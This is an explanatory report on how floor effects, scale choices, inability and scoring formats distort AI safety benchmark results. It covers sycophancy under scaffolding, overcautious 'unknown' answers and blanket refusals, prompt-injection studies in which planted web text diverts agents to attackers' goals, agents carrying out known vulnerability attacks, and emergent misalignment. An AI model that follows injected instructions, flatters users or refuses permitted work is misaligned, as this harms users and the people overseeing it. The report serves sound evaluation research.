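Because the changes have opposite signs, a floor can't be the whole explanation. Opus started highest and Llama 4 lowest, but they ended only 2.4 points apart. Map-reduce may make the original model matter less, so that every model ends up near the same safe rate. The scaffold would then have the same effect on all of them, and the sign of each change would depend only on whether the model started above or below that rate.

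The other three models provide a test. A straight line through the results for Opus and Llama 4 puts the common level at about 31% and implies that map-reduce removes 94% of each model's distance from that level. DeepSeek should then end at 31.3% and Mistral at 31.1%. Their actual rates were 30.4% and 33.4%, which is within the noise of a 500-item test. GPT-5.2 should have fallen from 42.5% to about 32%, but it rose to 45.8%, a gap of 14 points or about six standard errors.

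A pull toward a common level therefore fits four of the five models but clearly fails for the fifth, so it can't be a general property of the scaffold, though it may occur in most models. Random guessing is also a poor explanation, because it would have kept Opus near 50% on items with two options. Regression to the mean would also pull the highest and lowest scores inward, but the standard error of each direct score is about two points or less, far too small to explain changes of 17 and 19 points.

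Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, which sometimes repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions. Opus repeated these details for about half of the items and Llama 4 for about a quarter.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce, views left out | Map-reduce, views repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Llama 4's safe rate rose only where the sub-questions left out the user's views, and Opus's fell sharply only where the sub-questions included them. Across the five models, those that repeated the user's views more often also had less favourable changes in sycophancy, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

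This would explain the opposite signs by a real difference in how the models break up a question. The evidence is exploratory, though. The models may have repeated the user's views mainly on items where they would have agreed with the user anyway, and the final call always saw the whole original question, including those views. Some of Opus's decline may also come from answers that the software couldn't read, which counted as unsafe. Excluding those answers reduces Opus's decline under map-reduce from 14.7 points to 10.7 across the three multiple-choice benchmarks combined.

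### Effects whose ranking depends on the scale

The study also tested five models on multiple-choice questions and open-ended versions of the same items. The safe rate on the sycophancy items rose from 33.7% to 53.3% in the open-ended version, or 19.6 points. On BBQ it rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, or 4.8 points before rounding. Partly because of this difference, *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes resistance to sycophancy as the least stable of the properties it measured.

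In log-odds the order reverses. The change is about 0.8 for sycophancy and 2.0 for BBQ, where the number of unsafe answers fell from 34 out of 600 to 5. The safe rate on BBQ was so close to its ceiling that it could not have risen by more than 5.7 points. The claim that format matters more for sycophancy is therefore removable, while the direction of each change is not. (The two formats also had different scoring methods, so neither figure is purely an effect of format.)

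The ceiling also hid differences between models. Their safe rates on BBQ spanned 6.7 points in the multiple-choice version and 2.5 points in the open-ended one, but the narrower range doesn't show that the models had become more alike.

Gringras reported older figures for this comparison in a February 2026 forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The post gave a multiple-choice safe rate of 83.0% on BBQ and a gap of 16.2 points, and it included the Gemini sycophancy results that the revised paper excludes. It also said that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding", while the revised paper says more cautiously that its comparisons can't separate the effects of format and reasoning.

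### Review prompts on BBQ and TruthfulQA

Gringras also tested whether telling a model to review its answers helps. All six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items, first without a review and then in three versions that used the same number of calls but increasingly forceful instructions. Gringras instructed the models to look for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA.

The most forceful version raised the safe rate of all six models on TruthfulQA, but by very different amounts:

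| Model | No review | Forceful review | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 69.0% | 87.7% | 18.7 | 1.2 | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.7% | 91.7% | 12.0 | 1.0 | 59% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 83.7% | 90.0% | 6.3 | 0.6 | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 93.7% | 3.0 | 0.4 | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.7% | 97.0% | 4.3 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% |

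The review removed about 60% of the wrong answers from each of Llama 4, DeepSeek and Gemini. Llama 4 gained more than four times as many points as Gemini, but the differences in points among these three models come almost entirely from how many wrong answers they started with. Opus started with only five wrong answers and the review removed one, so we can learn very little from its result about how well the review works.

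On BBQ, the forceful review lowered every model's score, by amounts ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral. The largest loss is almost ten times the smallest in points but less than three times in log-odds. Two of the models had similar scores without a review, 92.7% for GPT-5.2 and 92.0% for Llama 4. With the review, GPT-5.2 fell to 79.7% and Llama 4 to 87.7%. Because they started so close together, the scale can't account for the difference between their losses, although 22 and 24 wrong answers without a review are too few to show that they were truly equal at the start.

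Most of the drop in scores was on questions where the text contained the answer. On those questions, the share of responses saying that the answer was unknown rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The models had become too cautious, and BBQ counts that as an error, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models became more biased.

Gemini's results are a reason to doubt that reviews help where a model does badly and hurt where it does well. Gemini started at nearly the same rate on both benchmarks, 93.7% on BBQ and 92.7% on TruthfulQA, then lost 4.0 points on one and gained 4.3 on the other. The review instructions and the questions also differed, so the starting rate alone doesn't determine whether a review helps or hurts.

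Gringras found a similar pattern for map-reduce across 23 combinations of model and benchmark. The higher the safe rate with direct questions, the more it tended to fall under map-reduce (rank correlation −0.41, p just under 0.05). Gringras cautions that the correlation may be partly arithmetic, because the direct rate is also used to calculate the change, and a bounded score has less room to rise when it starts high. Gringras adds that measuring how much the bounds contribute would take an explicit model of how effects depend on the starting rate.

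### Are less capable models more sensitive to wording?

These results don't bear directly on weak models, since the study included only large, recent ones. A small project from July 2026 covered a wider range of models. Participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing whether rewording a prompt changes how models behave, and whether it affects less capable models more. They tested 14 models on honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy, using 26 rewordings meant to keep each prompt's meaning. Language models judged the responses.

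Many of the models scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, and the participants warned about floor and ceiling effects. They found no general link between capability and sensitivity to wording, but one rewording, which presented the situation as hypothetical, increased sycophancy more in less capable models.

This is weak evidence. A few low-capability Llama models account for much of the correlation, so the correlation may reflect something particular to those models. The participants picked this result out of many combinations of test and rewording, some of which would show a correlation by chance, and they acknowledged the risk of cherry-picking. The sycophancy test also had only three original prompts. Repeating them many times gives a better estimate of how the models respond to those three, but little information about how they respond to others.

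Even if the link is real, it could be removable. Suppose a hypothetical framing doubles the odds of a sycophantic response in every model. A model that starts at 20% would rise to 33%, and a model that starts at 2% would rise to 4%. If the more capable models started out less sycophantic, they would look less sensitive for that reason alone. A first check would be to compare the changes in log-odds. A better one would be to find sycophancy prompts on which weak and strong models start at similar rates, well away from 0% and 100%, and apply the hypothetical framing to both.

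## Whether a low rate shows safety or inability

Two models may have the same unsafe rate even though one declines harmful requests and the other tries to fulfil them and fails.

### Three steps to an unsafe outcome

To do the harm that a request asks for, a model has to understand the request, attempt it, and succeed. Its unsafe rate is the product of three probabilities:

unsafe rate = P(understands) × P(attempts, if it understands) × P(succeeds, if it attempts)

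In the table, a weak model and a strong one both start at 2%, and then both receive the same upgrade to their capabilities.

| Model | Understands | Attempts | Succeeds | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| Strong | 100% | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |
| Weak, upgraded | 75% | 80% | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Strong, upgraded | 100% | 1.25% | 90% | 1.1% |

Before the upgrade, the weak model attempts most of the requests it understands but nearly always fails. The strong model could carry out most of them but declines 97.5% of them. A test that counts only the harmful requests a model completes gives both the same score.

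The upgrade halves three kinds of error: misunderstanding a request, overlooking that it is harmful, and failing to carry it out. The weak model never learned to refuse, so noticing harm more often doesn't change its behavior. Its unsafe rate rises to 31.5% because it understands and completes more requests. The strong model refuses whatever it recognizes as harmful. If it attempts harmful requests only when it overlooks the harm, the upgrade halves those attempts, and its unsafe rate falls to 1.1%.

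If the upgrade improved only execution, the strong model's rate could rise slightly, to at most 2.5% (the share of requests it attempts), while the weak model's rate could reach 80%.

Safety training that halved the attempts would lower both rates from 2% to 1%, a change that takes about 2,300 responses per arm to detect. If evaluators counted the weak model's attempts instead of completed harm, they would see a fall from 40% to 20%, which takes only about 80 responses per arm to detect.

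### Attacks begun and attacks completed

Real agents can also begin far more attacks than they complete. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that operate websites for a user. It planted text on the sites to divert the agent to an attacker's goal, a technique called prompt injection. Each setup went through 84 tests. A language-model judge decided whether the agent had left the user's task, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved.

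Depending on the setup, agents began to follow the attacker in about 16% to 86% of tests but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The table shows five of the thirteen setups.

| Setup | Diverted | Attack completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, warned about such text | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool-calling scaffold | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warned about such text | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
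| o1, instructions in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| o1, instructions in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |

The first two setups have the same attack completion rate, but GPT-4o mostly stayed on the user's task, while GPT-4o-mini left it more than half the time and rarely finished anything. The two versions of o1 are also hard to tell apart by completed attacks alone. Moving the instructions to another message cut diversions from 72 to 49, but completed attacks only fell from 14 to 13.

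Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". When they labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one setup, its first action served the attacker in nearly half the cases, but it often became confused later. It also occasionally went back to the user's task, so incompetence doesn't explain every incomplete attack. The strongest evidence for their reading is that o1, which did best on ordinary tasks on the same sites, also completed the most attacks.

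### Comparing harmful tasks with harmless ones

An agent that does nothing would be perfectly secure. To avoid mistaking inability for safety, evaluators can measure how often the agent completes harmless tasks. If an intervention lowers the completion rate on harmful tasks and leaves the rate on harmless tasks unchanged, the agent has probably become more selective. If both rates fall, it may just have become less able.

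*The Agent in the Middle* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) used this control to study web services that AI agents operate directly rather than through a website. The tests covered 44 known vulnerabilities in 12 families of web applications. A malicious user asked an agent to carry out a known attack through the service's interface, and a separate check established whether the harm had occurred. The agents also attempted 50 ordinary tasks.

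Yang, Hu and colleagues compared three agents on one interface, then one agent on three interfaces. The workflow interface offers a tool for each common task, and the endpoint interface offers one for each documented operation. The query interface accepts requests in plain language and translates them into a limited set of operations.

| Agent and interface | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
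|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 82% |
| Codex, workflow | 40 of 44 (91%) | 83% |
| Grok Build, workflow | 38 of 44 (86%) | 76% |
| Claude Code, endpoint | 42 of 44 (95%) | 89% |
| Claude Code, query | 17 of 44 (39%) | 41% |

(An attack counts if it succeeded at least once in repeated attempts, while the last column is an average over attempts, so the two columns are best compared by how they change.)

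Grok Build carried out slightly fewer attacks than the other agents, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks. Two of its attacks failed because of malformed or abandoned calls, and none failed because it refused. One of the two succeeded when the agent had a larger budget. Yang, Hu and colleagues rightly decline to rank the agents' security based on a difference of two cases.

The query interface blocked many more attacks, but it also halved the completion of ordinary tasks. To find out whether it blocked attacks only by removing functions, the researchers looked at the 17 attacks related to ordinary tasks that all three interfaces support. Of these, 16 succeeded through the endpoint interface, 15 through the workflow interface and 9 through the query interface, so missing functions don't explain all of the protection. In most of the attacks the query interface stopped, its translation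 step dropped the input the attack needed.

Harmless tasks are a good control only if they are about as difficult as the harmful ones. Evtimov and colleagues deliberately chose easy user tasks, such as adding a reaction to a post, and most setups completed more than half of them. The agents completed only 2% to 21% of the ordinary tasks in an older benchmark on the same sites. A high score on the easy tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent could have completed an attack with many steps.

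Harmless completion can also fall because an agent is too cautious. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear safe way to finish the task. It labels such runs "Incapable", the same label it gives to runs in which the agent gave up. 12.5% of runs received this label, but some of those agents may have been able to do the work.

### Conditional rates and the selection problem

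A conditional rate excludes cases in which a model never reached the decision that matters. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated one for agents that operate phones. They tested eight models at moments when the next action could be safe or unsafe, such as on a payment page that the user had not approved. A model could act safely, act unsafely, or do nothing useful, for example by tapping an irrelevant part of the screen. The main results cover 684 such moments.

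| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM was the worst of the eight at ordinary phone tasks, yet its unsafe rate is slightly lower than Gemini's. When AutoGLM did act on the decision, it chose the unsafe action a third of the time, compared with one time in seven for Gemini. A model can also be both weak and unsafe. GELab-Zero often failed to act, and when it did act, it usually chose the unsafe action.

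The two percentages in the last column may not be comparable, because AutoGLM took a relevant action at only about 195 of the 684 moments, while Gemini did so at about 495. If AutoGLM managed to act mainly on simple screens, the percentages describe different kinds of decisions.

In another October study, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examined this selection problem. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help fulfill it. The model first decided whether to fetch the page, a step they call tool admission. If it fetched the page, it then wrote an answer, which a judge labeled harmful or not.

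The conditional rate of harmful answers can fall while the overall rate rises. With English requests, Qwen-2.5-14B fetched the page 40.2% of the time and gave a harmful answer in 77.3% of those cases, or about 31% of all requests. With Haitian Creole requests, the harmful share of cases where it fetched the page fell to 69.3%. But it fetched the page 82.4% of the time, so about 57% of all requests ended in a harmful answer.

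Conversely, the conditional rate can rise when total harm falls. Suppose a model fetches the page for all of 100 requests, half subtle and half blatant, and gives harmful answers to 80% of the subtle ones and 20% of the blatant ones. That makes 50 harmful answers, a conditional rate of 50%. An intervention then makes the model decline all the blatant requests at the first step. Harmful answers fall to 40, but only 50 requests now get past that step, so the conditional rate rises to 80%. The model's answers look much more dangerous, even though it treats each remaining request exactly as before.

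One remedy is to compare only requests that a model accepted under both conditions. Nawal and colleagues did this when they told models to answer either in English or in the language of the fetched page. In four closed-weight models, the harmful share rose from 50.3% when the answer had to be in English to 57.4% when it had to be in the page's language.

This removes differences between the two sets of requests, but the language instruction could still influence which requests are compared, because the models saw it before deciding whether to fetch the page. The result applies only to requests for which a model fetches the page in both conditions. Measuring the share of all requests that end in harm avoids this problem because every request is counted, but it doesn't show which step changed.

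In the four smallest models (3 to 14 billion parameters), a lower conditional rate often reflected inability. Their average harmful share fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four languages with little text on the web. Refusals stayed at about 25% of answers, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In a separate test without tools, the models could state the goal of 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the other four languages, depending on the language.

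Nawal and colleagues also linked the two tests, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When the models understood a request, the share of harmful answers was no lower in the other languages (71.0%) than in English (67.9%). When they didn't understand it, the share fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages. A language model sorted the answers into refusals and failures, and no human checked the sorting, so those shares are approximate, but they fit the comprehension results.

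### When inability does harm

The three-step formula counts failure as harmless. Failure often is harmless when someone asks for help with a crime, but an agent that makes mistakes on an ordinary task can do damage even though nobody asked for anything harmful.

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured such damage in October, although it tests business performance rather than safety. Agents had to improve a customer's working system, such as one that handles insurance requests or drilling records. A score of 0 means the result was no better than leaving the system alone, and 1 means it matched an expert's solution. The score can be negative, for example if the new system pays claims it should have refused.

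The four lowest-scoring setups finished below zero on 57 to 79 of the 95 tasks (60% to 83%). Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 79 tasks, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 5.5. These negative scores are partly due to a deduction for contacting the customer's staff, which an agent can incur without breaking anything. Before that deduction, Mistral Small 4 still made things worse on 51 tasks, compared with one to four for the three leading models.

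A scale cut off at zero would hide damage. An agent that gains 0.5 on half of its tasks and loses 0.5 on the other half averages zero, but if every loss counted as zero, it would average 0.25 and appear to help. Yang and colleagues use a lower cut-off, counting any effect below −1 as −1 before the contact charge. On 23 tasks, Mistral Small 4 did more damage than the expert's solution did good, so its average of −0.32 understates the damage.

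### Scores near zero caused by the answer format

A capable model can also score zero if the scoring software doesn't recognize its answers. Jin, Du and colleagues (November 2026) compared interventions on AI agents across four models in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* The interventions included written skills and four levels of scaffold, from a bare prompt to one with error messages, retries and a final revision. The main results form 512 cells, each the average score for one combination of benchmark, model, skill and scaffold. These are capability scores, so higher is better.

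Sixteen cells scored below 2 out of 100. Twelve of them used the bare prompt, which on some benchmarks didn't specify an answer format. The three benchmarks with the most cells below 2 also had the three largest apparent gains from a richer scaffold, between 44 and 48 points.

On SQuAD, a reading test, the scorer accepts only a short answer that matches the expected one. When asked which company had won a free Super Bowl advertisement, one model replied with a full sentence and got no credit. When told to return only the shortest answer, it wrote "Death Wish Coffee" and passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.0 on this benchmark with the bare prompt and 85.4 with a scaffold that specified the format. The score of 0.0 reflected the format of its answers rather than an inability to read.

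Jin and colleagues rescored the saved responses, this time giving credit if a reasonably short response contained a correct answer.

| Benchmark | Gain with the original scoring | Gain with more tolerant scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 44.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HotpotQA, with the source text supplied | 48.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Amazon SOP, a long procedure with tools | 48.0 points | 46.3 points |

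The first two gains came almost entirely from format. A manual check found that the tolerant rule sometimes credited wrong answers, which slightly overstates the role of format but doesn't change this conclusion. The third gain barely changed when the scoring ignored differences such as capital letters and spacing, even though Amazon SOP had six floor cells. About half of the improvement from error messages and retries on this benchmark came from clear repairs, such as collecting required information before submitting, while up to 40% may have come from meeting the required answer structure. A floor cell is therefore a reason to inspect the responses, but doesn't by itself show that a gain is false.

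In a safety test, the effect of a format failure depends on how the test scores unreadable answers. If they count as unsafe, as in the multiple-choice part of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a format instruction can raise the safe rate without changing the model's choices. If a malformed command does nothing, the same instruction can raise the unsafe rate by making harmful commands work. Evtimov and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding o1 when paired with a scaffold whose format it didn't follow, because that pairing also performed poorly on ordinary tasks.

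### Coherence filters

Some safety tests use a second score to separate harmful answers from garbled ones. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, which occurs when training a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* tested models with eight open-ended questions, and a judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

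Without a coherence filter, a judge might score garbled responses as misaligned. If researchers use one, the misalignment rate depends on how they count the garbled responses. They can keep them in the denominator as not misaligned, or drop them and report the misaligned share of the coherent responses.

Ed and Anna cite an earlier model with 32 billion parameters that was misaligned 6% of the time and coherent 67% of the time. Their own small model Llama-1B was misaligned 9% of the time and coherent 95% of the time. If the misalignment figures are shares of all responses, Llama-1B gave misaligned responses 1.5 times as often as the larger model, but the rates among coherent responses are nearly equal, at about 9.5% and 9.0%. Whether incoherent responses are counted matters much less for their best models, which were up to 40% misaligned and 99% coherent.

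Whether to count incoherent responses matters more when an intervention damages a model's writing. Suppose 10 of 100 responses are misaligned, and an intervention garbles half of all responses at random. If the garbled responses stay in the denominator, the misaligned rate falls from 10% to 5%, although the model behaves no better. Dropping them leaves 5 out of 50, which is still 10%. But if the intervention garbles 8 of the 10 misaligned responses and 42 of the 90 others, dropping them gives 2 out of 50, or 4%, because the remaining responses are no longer a fair sample. Reporting the misaligned, aligned and incoherent shares of all responses lets readers see how much of a change could come from damaged writing.

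A coherence filter also can't catch a fluent response that is wrong through ignorance. A January 2026 forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, after it was trained on customer-service conversations. The model told a user it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The usual judge marked this as misaligned, but the post attributes it to a lack of knowledge. The models had also learned to drift into fiction or write database queries, and the judge flagged those responses too.

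The post's remedy was to describe the training data to the judge and tell it to look only for a general shift towards misaligned behaviour, which lowered the measured rates. In a comment, a researcher who worked on the original emergent-misalignment study argued that such errors matter less for showing that the effect exists than for comparing its strength between models. If weak models make more of these mistakes, they can look more misaligned than strong ones for that reason alone.

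Whether the answer about the outlet should count toward the unsafe rate depends on what the rate is for. The answer is poor evidence that training gave the model bad intentions, but a user who followed the advice could die, so a test of whether the model is safe to release should count it.

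## How item response theory describes a test that is too hard or too easy

A plain safe rate gives every item the same weight, so declining to help with an openly stated murder plan counts as much as declining a disguised request that fools most models. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that adding up scores this way is itself a measurement model with strong assumptions, the most obvious being equal weighting. Item response theory instead estimates each item's difficulty and places items and test-takers on one scale. A test is too hard or too easy for a test-taker if its items lie far from that test-taker's position on the scale.

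Item response theory comes from educational testing. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, traces it to a 1943 paper by D.N. Lawley of the University of Edinburgh and credits Frederic Lord of the Educational Testing Service with most of its later development. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in the 1960s, and Allan Birnbaum proposed the versions with two and three parameters per item.

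### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter version, the chance of a safe response to an item is:

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the latent ability of the language model taking the test, meaning its position on the common scale.
- b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a safe response has a 50% chance.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises around b.
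- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

This formula uses "safe" where educational testing uses "correct", as do *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026). "Ability" is therefore slightly misleading, because a high θ means only that a model tends to respond safely. A weak model that can't follow harmful requests may also have a high θ. A difficult item is one that even fairly safe models often answer unsafely.

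The zero point of the scale is a convention, usually the average test-taker, and most test-takers fall between −3 and +3.

The table gives the chance of a safe response to three example items.

| Item | θ = −3 | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a = 1, b = −1 | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| B: a = 2, b = −1 | 1.8% | 50% | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| C: a = 1, b = 1 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% |

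On a graph with θ along the bottom, each item is an S-shaped curve, almost flat near 0% on the left, steep in the middle and almost flat near 100% on the right. Item C's curve is item A's moved two units to the right. Item B's curve passes through 50% at the same point as item A's but is twice as steep there, so the two cross. Item B is therefore harder than item A for models to the left of the crossing and easier for models to the right.

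Rasch's one-parameter version gives all items the same discrimination, so their curves never cross. The number of safe responses then contains all the test's information about θ. In the two-parameter version, each item counts in proportion to its discrimination, so it also matters which items got a safe response.

### How much one response reveals

How far a single response narrows down θ depends on the slope of the curve and on the noise. The slope, which works out to a × P(1−P), is the amount by which the chance of a safe response changes as θ changes. The noise is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, P(1−P). Item information is the squared slope divided by this variance:

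I(θ) = [a × P(1−P)]² / [P(1−P)] = a² × P(1−P)

The product P(1−P) is largest, at 0.25, when a safe response has a 50% chance, and it shrinks towards zero as that chance approaches 0% or 100%. This makes sense, since we learn little from a response we could have predicted.

If responses to different items are independent given θ, the test information is the sum of the information from each item. The standard error of the estimated θ is one divided by the square root of the test information.

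If a model at θ = −4 takes a test of 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, its chance of a safe response on each item is 1.8%. Each item then provides 0.0177 units of information and the whole test about 1.8, so the standard error of the θ estimate is 1/√1.8, or 0.75.

| 100 items with a = 1 | Model | Expected safe rate | Test information | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | θ = −4 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
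| b = 0 | θ = 0 | 50% | 25 | 0.20 |
| b = 0 | θ = 4 | 98.2% | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| b = −4 | θ = −4 | 50% | 25 | 0.20 |

The first and last rows describe the same model. Its safe rate is at the floor on the first test and in the middle of the scale on the last, where the same number of items measures θ almost four times as precisely. To match that precision with items at b = 0, an evaluator would need about 1,400 of them. The floor therefore results from a mismatch between the items and the model.

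The third row shows a fairly safe model on a test that is too easy for it, which is the more common case in safety testing. The model's unsafe rate is 1.8%, near the floor, and the loss of information is exactly the same.

The curve is so flat near the floor that a small error in the safe rate becomes a large error in θ. Between θ = −4 and θ = −5, the safe rate only falls from 1.8% to 0.7%. Estimates of θ are therefore imprecise there, even though the standard error of the rate, √(p(1−p)/n), gets smaller. With 100 responses, that standard error is 5 percentage points at a rate of 50% and only 1.3 points at 1.8%.

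Classical test theory, the older approach, uses one standard error for everyone in a population who takes a test, while in item response theory the error varies along the scale. *Test and item information functions in dexter* (dexterities, 2018), following Embretson, lists this as the first of the main differences between the two.

High discrimination doesn't protect a test from this problem. It makes things worse for a model far from the items, since a steep curve flattens out sooner. For 100 items at b = 0:

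| Discrimination | Test information at θ = 0 | Test information at θ = −4 | Standard error at θ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| a = 1 | 25 | 1.8 | 0.75 |
| a = 2 | 100 | 0.13 | 2.7 |

The items that best separate average models can thus be the least informative about very weak or very strong ones. The usual advice to keep the most discriminating items is sound only if their difficulties also cover the range of ability among the models being tested.

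### A score of exactly zero

The standard error of 0.75 is too low, because it comes from an approximation that works well only when a test contains plenty of information. The model at θ = −4 should give about two safe responses to the 100 items at b = 0. The best estimate of θ is −4.6 if it gives one safe response, −3.9 if it gives two, and −3.5 if it gives three. It will give none about 16% of the time.

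The usual way to estimate θ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed responses most probable. If all 100 responses are unsafe, that probability is (1 − P(safe))^100, which keeps growing as θ falls, so the estimate is minus infinity. A perfect score gives an estimate of plus infinity. Baker writes that programs handle both cases by dropping the test-taker from the analysis and printing a row of asterisks.

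That rule would suit safety tests poorly, because an all-safe result may be the most interesting one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid it by adding a prior, an assumption about which values of θ are plausible before the test. Their prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is the value of θ that best balances the prior against the responses. This gives −3.4 for a model with no safe responses to the 100 items and +3.4 for a model with 100.

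These estimates are finite, but they depend heavily on the prior. If the prior's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the estimate for a perfect score would be 4.5. The estimate also depends on the length of the test. Under the original prior, a model with 1,000 safe responses to 1,000 such items would get an estimate of 5.2, so the estimates for two models with perfect scores can differ by almost two units because one test was longer.

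Items have the same problem. If every model in a study responds safely to an item, its estimated difficulty runs to minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, which can't distinguish between the models in the study. But the items could still be useful for measuring a much less safe model, and an item bank calibrated on safe models tends to lose them.

### Guessing

On a multiple-choice test, the curve should not fall to zero on the left, because a model that picks at random will sometimes choose the safe option. The three-parameter version adds a guessing level, c:

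P(safe) = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

With four options, one of them safe, c would be about 0.25. The item information becomes:

I(θ) = a² × [(1 − P)/P] × [(P − c)/(1 − c)]²

Guessing always lowers an item's information, and the loss is proportionally largest at low ability, where nearly all the safe responses are lucky guesses. Baker works through an item with a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.2. At θ = −1 its information is 0.016, about a seventh of the 0.11 it would have without guessing.

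In the central example, a guessing level of 0.25 reduces the test information at θ = −4 from 1.8 to 0.09. The standard error rises from 0.75 to 3.3, so a 95% interval would be about 13 units wide, which is wider than the range that contains most test-takers. For a model at θ = 4, the information drops only from 1.8 to 1.3.

Infinite estimates also become much more common. The best estimate of θ is minus infinity for any safe rate of 25% or less, not just for zero, because such a rate is no better than chance. The model at θ = −4 would score that low more than 40% of the time.

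Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, objects that "Items never guess — people do", and that some people guess more readily than others. The objection also applies to language models. One weak model may choose a letter at random while another writes "Okay" and gets no credit, so the same item has a different guessing level for each model.

A four-parameter version adds an upper limit, which could represent a judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, no model's measured safe rate can exceed 98% on average. At θ = 4, this limit reduces the test information from 1.8 to 0.8. Few researchers use this version because the extra parameter is hard to estimate.

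### Comparing θ before and after an intervention

A fairly safe model at θ = 3 has an unsafe rate of 4.7% on the 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0. A helpful intervention that raises θ to 4 reduces the unsafe rate to 1.8%, while a harmful one that lowers θ to 2 increases it to 11.9%. The harm looks two and a half times as large as the benefit in percentage points, even though both interventions change θ by one unit.

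So far θ has added nothing to the log-odds, because for identical items with a = 1 the log-odds of the safe rate are θ − b. This no longer holds when a test mixes items of different difficulty. Suppose a test has 90 blatant requests at b = −4 and 10 subtle ones at b = 2, and a model is at θ = 2.

| Measure | Helpful, θ from 2 to 3 | Harmful, θ from 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | 5.2% to 2.8% | 5.2% to 7.9% |
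| Change in points | −2.5 | +2.7 |
| Change in log-odds of the unsafe rate | −0.66 | +0.44 |
| Change in θ | +1 | −1 |

Here the log-odds of the overall rate also create a false asymmetry, which favors the helpful intervention. Almost all the unsafe responses come from the ten subtle requests, where the model's rate of unsafe responses is in the middle of the scale, but the calculation treats all 100 requests as if each had a 5.2% risk. An estimate of θ accounts for which items were hard for the model.

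This corrects the size of the effects but doesn't make them equally easy to detect. On the test with 100 identical items, the standard error of the change is 0.89 for the helpful intervention and 0.56 for the harmful one, because the helpful one moves the model further from the items' difficulty. A study of that size would still detect the harm more often than the benefit.

A prior can bring the false asymmetry back, because it pulls every estimate towards zero and pulls harder where the test contains less information. If each test gave exactly the expected number of safe responses, the prior used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would put the model at 2.54 before any intervention, 2.99 after the helpful one and 1.84 after the harmful one. The benefit would look like 0.45 units and the harm like 0.71, although both are actually 1. Researchers who compare interventions near the floor should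 therefore try several priors, or report how probable the responses are at different values of θ.

### What must hold for the comparison

According to Baker, different sets of items give the same θ, apart from sampling error, if all the items measure the same underlying trait and their parameters are on a common scale. A comparison before and after an intervention depends on both conditions, and also on the assumed curve fitting the data.

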